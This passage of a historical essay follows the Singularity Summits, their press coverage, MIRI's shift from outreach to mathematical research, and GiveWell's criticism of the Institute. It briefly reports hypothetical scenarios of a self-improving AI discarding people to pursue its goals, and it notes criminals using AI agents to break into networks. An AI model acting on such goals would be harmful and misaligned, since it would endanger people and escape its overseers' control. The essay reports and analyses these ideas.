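| Self-copying nanotechnology eats all living matter | 5% |
| Global warming runs out of control | 5% |

The shares add up to 110%, so either Bailey's estimates were a little high or some people voted twice, but the order is probably still right. Only about one person in twenty chose the robots, although the Institute existed to prevent that outcome and Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, had opened the summit by explaining how it could happen. Some of the others may still have taken the danger seriously. Each person was supposed to pick one answer, and somebody who thought AI was the greatest threat of the century could worry more about an engineered disease that might appear the following year. People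 voting by a show of hands also rarely rank dangers by how much they could destroy, as Bostrom had argued in 2006 that they should.

Thiel himself answered that the Singularity would take too long. He argued that without fast growth Americans might have to save 40% of their incomes and work until they were 80. Even in a stagnant economy where savings earn nothing, someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85 needs to save only about 31% of each year's income to keep spending at the same level. Saving 40% from 20 to 80 would pay for forty years of retirement, until the age of 120. Thiel's figures make sense only if people also live much longer, as many in the audience hoped to.

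Later that day Thiel joined Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher who wants to cure ageing, for a panel that Vassar moderated. The New Atlantis (2009) describes the discussion as "on no particular topic". Vassar asked when each man had realised he wanted to change the world. De Grey had wanted to be a great pianist until he saw that there were already plenty. He took up ageing later, when he found to his horror that nobody was trying to stop it. Yudkowsky said that once he knew there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". A few people laughed and clapped, and Schulman thought the audience seemed uncomfortable with Yudkowsky.

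The only real disagreement was about how to persuade people. De Grey thought it important to embarrass people who defend ageing. Thiel said he preferred to explain his views, because people have different values and may have deep reasons for their beliefs. The founder of Fight Aging! had proposed a third method in 2006, defending the most extreme position the facts allow so that less extreme positions start to look moderate. Thiel's method would probably have worked best on a reporter like Schulman, who found him easily the most charming person on the stage.

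In The New Atlantis, Schulman had already criticised Yudkowsky's talk on cognitive biases, and he was wrong on one point. The talk covered the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more believable when it has more details, which was a useful warning at a conference full of detailed stories about the future. Schulman called it a "ridiculous example" because plausible does not mean probable. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had asked people about probability. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year, and they asked a second group about the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher odds, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

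### The Rapture of the Nerds

Some evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, an event in which God will lift the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else to a time of disaster. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and the comparison often came up in connection with the summits. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum used the version "rapture of the geeks" and explained it by the promise that people who uploaded their minds would never have to die. *Calling all transhumanists* (2009), a preview of the New York summit, said that the Singularity was to futurists what the Rapture was to fundamentalist Christians. The environmentalist Stewart Brand told The Independent in 2010 that he thought the description was correct. When a reader of The New Atlantis made the comparison, Schulman agreed, except that transhumanists want to bring about the Rapture themselves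 rather than wait for God.

Hughes, a friend of the movement, had made the most careful version of the criticism on stage in 2007. He admitted to utopian and apocalyptic moods of his own and said that they moved him to work for things like arms control. But he worried that millennialism, the expectation of a perfect age after some great upheaval, distorts judgement. He said that singularitarians, when pressed, would admit that the outcome could be a catastrophe and then insist on going full speed ahead, because friendly AI would arrive "just like Jesus Christ, descending with a host of angels".

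He then answered the objection that people who worry about nuclear war aren't called religious. He agreed that they shouldn't be, because those who fear a nuclear war and support arms control and diplomacy are dealing with a real risk. But he thought it was magical thinking to be always certain that the war is coming, or to expect a few people in a laboratory to save everyone.

This form of the comparison is the most useful because it identifies mistakes that anyone can check for. Calling an idea religious doesn't show that it is false, but certainty without good evidence is a mistake on any subject. Hughes's charge fits some of the speakers better than others. Yudkowsky did not assume that the Singularity would go well. In a newspaper preview of the first summit, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he said it could turn out "very, very good" or "very, very bad", depending on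 whether people handled it properly. But his institute did expect a small group to solve the problem for everyone else, which Hughes also criticized.

In an e-mail quoted in the press column *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite* (2011), Kurzweil called the comparison with religion "incorrect". He said that religions began before science and rest on faith, while his thesis rested on a detailed analysis of the history of technology. In the same column a New York pastor, Michael Lindvall, compared Kurzweil's teaching to Gnosticism, an ancient movement whose followers hoped to save themselves through secret knowledge. That comparison is weak, since Kurzweil published his charts in a bestseller. Kevin Kelly made a better point when he described Kurzweil's position as faith because Kurzweil had an answer to every objection and no doubts at all.

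Kurzweil's reply doesn't deal with this, because a person can have good data and still be much surer than the data justify. The best evidence for Kelly comes from the last summit. After Kurzweil's talk, a man stood up and said in a faltering voice that he was in his sixties too. "Do you think we'll make it?" he asked. Kurzweil answered at once that in 25 years medicine would add a year of life for every year that passed, and that they had "a very good chance of making it through". That put the date at 2037, when the man would be about ninety. In 2006 Kurzweil had put it at 2021, so his date had moved back sixteen years in six, but he was just as confident.

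Vinge took the question more lightly. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) observed that anyone who popularises the Singularity will meet journalists who ask about the Rapture of the Nerds. He recommended Kurzweil's good-natured answer in *The Singularity Is Near*, a photograph of himself holding a placard like a street preacher. He added that one of his paths to the Singularity, a world full of tiny networked sensors and computers, was closer to animism, the belief that ordinary objects have spirits. He concluded that there were "religious analogies in all directions", because technology now touches the deepest questions about the mind. If so, a religious analogy is little evidence for or against a forecast.

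In 2010 Vinge called the Singularity only the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. But two years later Azhar quoted him as saying that it would happen "independent of what anyone does or thinks", like an avalanche. Hughes had warned against this kind of certainty.

Shermer proposed a different test. He becomes suspicious when a prophet expects the biggest event in history to fall within his own lifetime, and said he would like to hear one predict it for the year 7510. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, so he would live to see it only if his medical regime works. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of forecasts also gave little support to the idea that people predict AI will arrive in time to save them. Shermer's own forecast, that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, looks much worse in 2026 than Kurzweil's. He also made fun of a technical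 failure at the summit, where the organisers asked him to speak early because nobody could fix another speaker's small robots. The robots couldn't communicate, probably because of interference from a microphone or the wireless network.

### Who was missing

Three days before the first summit, Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who later criticised Legg's formula, complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that nobody on the programme favoured government regulation of intelligent machines. McKibben wanted a complete ban, which Hibbard thought shameful because of the benefits people would lose. Kurzweil supported regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but had written that a greater intelligence would always get round the precautions of a lesser one. In Hibbard's view, Yudkowsky saw the dangers clearly but had only contempt for regulation, and hoped that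 his institute's friendly AI would take over the world before governments could react. Hibbard thought Bostrom might raise the subject but knew of nothing by him that favoured regulating AI.

Hibbard also doubted Kurzweil's assurance that AI would share our values because it would be part of us. He wrote that some people's values have caused others great misery, and that a few radically enhanced humans with all their competitive instincts could create a society that most people would never choose. He wanted treaties on intelligent weapons and a public movement for AI safety like those for the environment and consumer protection. He suggested Hughes as the obvious speaker and the Dalai Lama as an interesting one.

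The transcript of Bostrom's talk supports the complaint, since he called for more research but not for regulation. The Stanford audience therefore heard arguments for going ahead carefully and for stopping, but not for the middle course of regulation, which governments have since begun to take. The organisers invited Hughes the following year, when he proposed licences for dangerous AI, but the Dalai Lama never spoke at a summit.

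Many leading AI researchers discussed the same questions elsewhere. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI in the United States, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. After months of discussion by e-mail and telephone, its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA safely. Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noting that the biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

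The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman wrote that Kurzweil's utopia and films about robot revolts both frighten people because both involve losing control of the machines. They recommended telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is much of what AI safety researchers do now. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which makes it hard to see how the panel could be confident that one was unlikely. A year later, Chalmers's paper supplied the kind of definition they had asked for.

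The panel's predictions about the near future were more accurate. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might build AI into malicious software that studied its victims and then acted secretly, though it knew of no such case at the time. By 2026 criminals were using AI agents to break into computer networks. The panel also foresaw disputes about who is liable for a machine's decisions, and problems with machines that express feelings they don't have.

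The New York Times reported the meeting in a very different tone. Its article, as quoted by Strudelkugel in the Slashdot post *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, describes the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. The alarm had some basis, since the panel was concerned about crime and warfare, but a reader would not guess from the article that most members thought a large-scale loss of control unlikely.

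### How reporters described the danger

The AP's report on the 2007 summit reached the most readers, because papers and websites around the world reprinted it. It opens with a comparison to black holes and moves on to brain implants. It also reports that Yudkowsky's greatest fear is that a brilliant inventor will create an amoral, self-improving AI "that turns hostile". The blogger Gregory Sullivan quoted this passage in *Holy Cow! It's A Computer.!Get In The Car!* and responded that Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, must now be active. He added that after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's chess computer, Kasparov could go home and make a peanut butter sandwich while the computer just sat there. The engineering site GlobalSpec carried the AP story under a neutral headline, *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007), while China Daily in Beijing chose a more alarming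 one, *Fear the machine* (2007).

The problem with the AP's version was the word "hostile". Omohundro had argued the same weekend that a machine can be dangerous without ill will, and his chess machine had none. A reader who pictures an angry robot can easily dismiss the idea, as Sullivan did.

Bailey explained this better than any other reporter. His 2007 article for Reason, despite its joke headline about pets, sets out Omohundro's four drives one by one. In 2009 he reported Salamon's point that a smarter intelligence might get rid of people because their matter wasn't arranged in the best way for its goals. Reason is a libertarian magazine, which may explain why he trusted a small nonprofit with the problem more than any government.

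In Forbes, Myers presented the danger as powerlessness, quoting Vassar's prediction that people living after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world", but she spent more of the article on robot cars, brain implants and where investors might make money. An insurance agent in the audience asked what would happen to his industry if cars stopped crashing. Myers also interviewed Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended and said that none of his colleagues had ever mentioned the Singularity. She concluded that the speakers' vision was "a little horrifying at times" but seemed well meant.

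The organisers encouraged the starker versions. At a party before the 2010 summit, Vassar told The Independent that there were two possible futures: either robots kill you and everyone you love, or you live forever. He said it with a hint of mischief, but the AAAI panel had complained about this choice between catastrophe and utopia.

Lev Grossman set his cover story for Time (2011) at the same summit, and called the atmosphere "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". Campaigners for floating cities handed out pamphlets, and an android chatted with visitors in a corner. Grossman described the danger in biological terms, writing that bringing a superior life-form into your own environment is "a basic Darwinian error". This is easier to grasp than Omohundro's argument, but it suggests that machines would compete with people because all living things do, when the real question is what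 goals their builders give them. Grossman also reported that Kurzweil admitted some of the risk cannot be removed, because nobody knows what an advanced AI would choose to do. The cover line, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", did not mention the danger.

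## How the summits ended and what they left behind

The October 2012 summit was the last. On 6 December Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the event. Kurzweil had cofounded the organization and was its chancellor. Singularity University, which doesn't award degrees, had taught students and business leaders about fast-moving technologies at a NASA site in Silicon Valley since 2009.

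The buyer also got the Singularity Institute's brand and its web domain, singularity.org. The Institute agreed to change its name and to help produce the summit in some later years. Neither side announced the price. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, called the proceeds "a sizable chunk of funding" in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). Most of the money went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. Muehlhauser credited the sale to Vassar, who had resigned more than a year earlier, and compared it to a start-up founder's "successful exit".

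The Institute gave up little income. Its staff had told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the summit was only slightly profitable (interview notes in Karnofsky 2011). At the time, the Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and Thiel had given it $250,000 over the previous year.

### From outreach to mathematics

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years building a movement and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He used the same phrase in MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), an appeal for donations, which gave him good reason to present the past favorably. But a year later, in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he wrote that the decision to cut back on outreach had depended on selling the summit, and that the Institute would have kept running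 it if nobody had bought it. Singularity University had approached the Institute in late 2011, so the new strategy was partly a response to an offer.

MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January. Researchers had told the Institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", so it chose a bland one modeled on the Santa Fe Institute's.

*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) gave two reasons for doing less outreach. It was not clear that more outreach would achieve much, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were now doing the same work with a prestige that MIRI couldn't match. MIRI chose mathematics over philosophy and strategy because mathematicians will work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they care about its purpose. As evidence, Muehlhauser cited Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who had commented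 on a draft result within hours of it appearing on MIRI's blog.

One problem that Yudkowsky was writing up that spring is an example of the mathematics MIRI meant. It concerns a machine that acts only after proving that the action is safe, and that is designing a better machine with the same rule. To approve the design, it would have to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that no consistent formal system can prove this in general about its own proofs. The machine could safely approve a successor that reasoned in a weaker system, but that successor would need a weaker one still, so the systems would keep getting weaker along Good's chain of ever better machines.

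Each workshop cost only about $5,000. Four people attended the first, in November 2012, and produced a logic that can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a rich enough language cannot define truth for its own sentences, and the new logic got around this limit by using probabilities.

### What became of the event

Singularity University held no summit in 2013, and the series never resumed, although MIRI's page still describes it as an annual conference that the two organisations produce together. Singularity University put its own name on events in other countries instead. The speakers at one in Canada included a cofounder of Blockchain Canada, according to the University of Toronto's *SingularityU summit another example of Toronto's emerging innovation hub status*. A panel on AI in medicine had a hospital ethicist and a researcher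 whose company detects signs of dementia in recorded speech.

Melbourne also hosted offshoots in 2010, 2011 and 2012. Six of the ten speakers on record there also spoke at the American summits, including Chalmers, Goertzel, Hutter and Omohundro. The Australian events therefore did more to bring the same arguments to a new audience than to add new speakers.

### How the programme changed

The talk lists on MIRI's page show that the summit had been moving towards Singularity University's interests for years. The table leaves out introductions, panels, debates and interviews. It sorts the other talks by title, or by content where a good account exists. Talks that treat the brain as a model for AI do not count as biology.

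| Summit | Talks | Dangers of AI and how to make it safe | Longevity, medicine and biology | Business and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2008 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2009 | 26 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2011 | 23 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2012 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the first two years, 8 of the 31 talks, about a quarter, were about the dangers of AI. In the last three years 3 of 57 were, and two of those were by the Institute's own staff (Yudkowsky in 2011 and Muehlhauser in 2012). The share rises to one in seven if five talks with ambiguous titles from 2011 and 2012, such as Vinge's "Who's Afraid of First Movers?", are included, still well below the earlier quarter. Talks on longevity, medicine and biology rose from none in the first two years to twelve in the last three.

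The Institute drew up these programmes itself and may have wanted variety, since the same few people could not explain the same danger every year. The summit became a general conference on future technology. Singularity University planned to broaden it further by organising it around the university's eight subjects of study, one of which combined AI and robotics.

### The two camps

In the press release about the sale, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained to the summit audience about people who conflated its meanings. After the sale, the word belonged to the school of accelerating change, and the people worried about an intelligence explosion had to find another name.

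Singularity University and MIRI parted on friendly terms, but their outlooks diverged widely. Singularity University's chief executive, Rob Nail, described its mission as making leaders aware of the "disruptive implications and opportunities" of accelerating technologies and helping them to innovate. MIRI became steadily more pessimistic. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy, because he thought humanity was very unlikely to solve the alignment problem in time. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued the same case against More the following January.

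MIRI later returned to outreach. In January 2024 it announced that its priorities were policy and public communication, and that it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. Eleven years earlier it had sold the Singularity Summit, its best-known platform, partly because Oxford could do outreach better. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024.

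Thiel had been close to both camps. He advised and funded the Institute, and according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, the 2007 summit began with a party for about a hundred people at his San Francisco house. He was still on good terms with this circle in 2013, when, according to *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit, a meeting for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible.

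He described the break in remarks at the Oxford Union in January 2023, which the blog New Savanna (2023) transcribed. He recalled that the Singularity Institute had wanted technology to go faster, with a little care. By 2015, when he got back in touch with people there, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He said the whole thing had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", and he thought the people there had become Luddites.

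Thiel was right that the Institute had changed, but he dated the change too late. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up AI and turned to its dangers around 2003, three years before the first summit. Thiel's memory matches the mission statement still on the Institute's website in 2006, which Emerson had to disown as out of date, but not the talks Yudkowsky gave at the summits Thiel helped pay for.

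### Karnofsky's criticism

Karnofsky had noticed this mismatch long before Thiel spoke about it. In May 2012 he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive backers, but he had watched both speak at the summits and had the impression that they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation, and Kurzweil thought safety came from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they might be supporting the Institute for the summit's sake, or to encourage ambitious technology in general.

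He had three objections to the Institute's reasoning. He thought switching on a machine would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the proof that its goals were friendly. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the Institute had ignored a safer design, in which a very intelligent machine would be a "tool" that reports what it has calculated, not an "agent" that acts on it. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route but does not drive the car. Finally, he objected that the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. If ordinary software improved first, it might change the world so much that any theory worked out in advance would be useless.

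Jaan Tallinn, the Skype cofounder who became one of the Institute's donors, had already replied to the argument about tools in a published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He said such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that kept asking it what to do next and then did it. Developers have since done more or less this with language models, which by themselves only produce text. Their software runs a model in a loop, carries out the commands it writes and feeds back the results. Customers pay for these agents because they are more useful than advice.

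Karnofsky had expected that some people might do this to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anybody so reckless would not stop to use a theory of friendliness either, so the world would need security measures against such people more than it needed the theory. His argument has held up well, since the companies that build AI went ahead without such a theory. Dario Amodei, who joined the call with Tallinn and later cofounded Anthropic, also doubted the theory, but because he found the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built.

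Karnofsky was harsher about the organisation. He saw few achievements that outsiders would recognise, and he knew of no good evidence for the staff's belief that they were unusually rational. He also complained that the Institute had never properly explained a theft in 2009 of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways the Institute had not yet clearly explained in writing.

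The new strategy of 2013 addressed some of these points by putting most of the effort into research that mathematicians could judge. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell. By July 2022 the foundation had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, nearly sixty times what Thiel gave in the year before the 2011 interview.

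### What the summits changed

MIRI claimed that the summits and its other outreach had brought its mission to thousands of people and greatly enlarged its networks. The networks are easy to document. In the January 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser listed Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Tegmark among the academics Vassar had won over, and all three spoke at summits. Chalmers's paper on the singularity grew out of his summit talk, and Thiel's investment in DeepMind came from a meeting around the 2010 event.

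There is less evidence that the summits recruited people to work on AI safety. Tallinn said in 2011 that the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He valued the summit as a place to discuss and spread the ideas, but did not say it had persuaded him. According to the Institute's staff, he had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal and found nobody. Muehlhauser thought Vassar's most important contribution was the community he began building in New York in 2006 and 2007, two years before the summit first came to the city. That community supplied several staff members and donors.

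Whenever Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI, such as donating or doing research, he also asked how they had first come across it. The most common answer in 2013 was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments. The second was *The Sequences*, his essays on clear thinking. Even the volunteer who transcribed the 2012 talks had discovered rationality through the Harry Potter story. Muehlhauser thought that direct appeals about superintelligence had attracted people interested in future technology, while the fiction and essays attracted people who wanted to reason better, and that these people were more likely to act. His tally was informal and may miss people whom the summits influenced but who never contacted MIRI.

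Interest in MIRI did not collapse in the year without a summit, which is a rough test of how much MIRI depended on the event. Its newsletter grew from 9,152 to 10,024 subscribers, and its new website drew almost twice as many visitors a month as the old one had in a period that included the last summit. The new site and address probably explain much of the increase in visitors.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the summits changed anyone's opinions. That would have required surveying the same people before and after, and Muehlhauser admitted that the value of even the 2013 outreach was difficult to measure. Karnofsky comes closest to a recorded before-and-after case. In the GiveWell Blog's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, and that the Institute was not a strong choice for donors.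 He was open to changing his mind and planned to attend that August. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether his position was still the same, he said it was.
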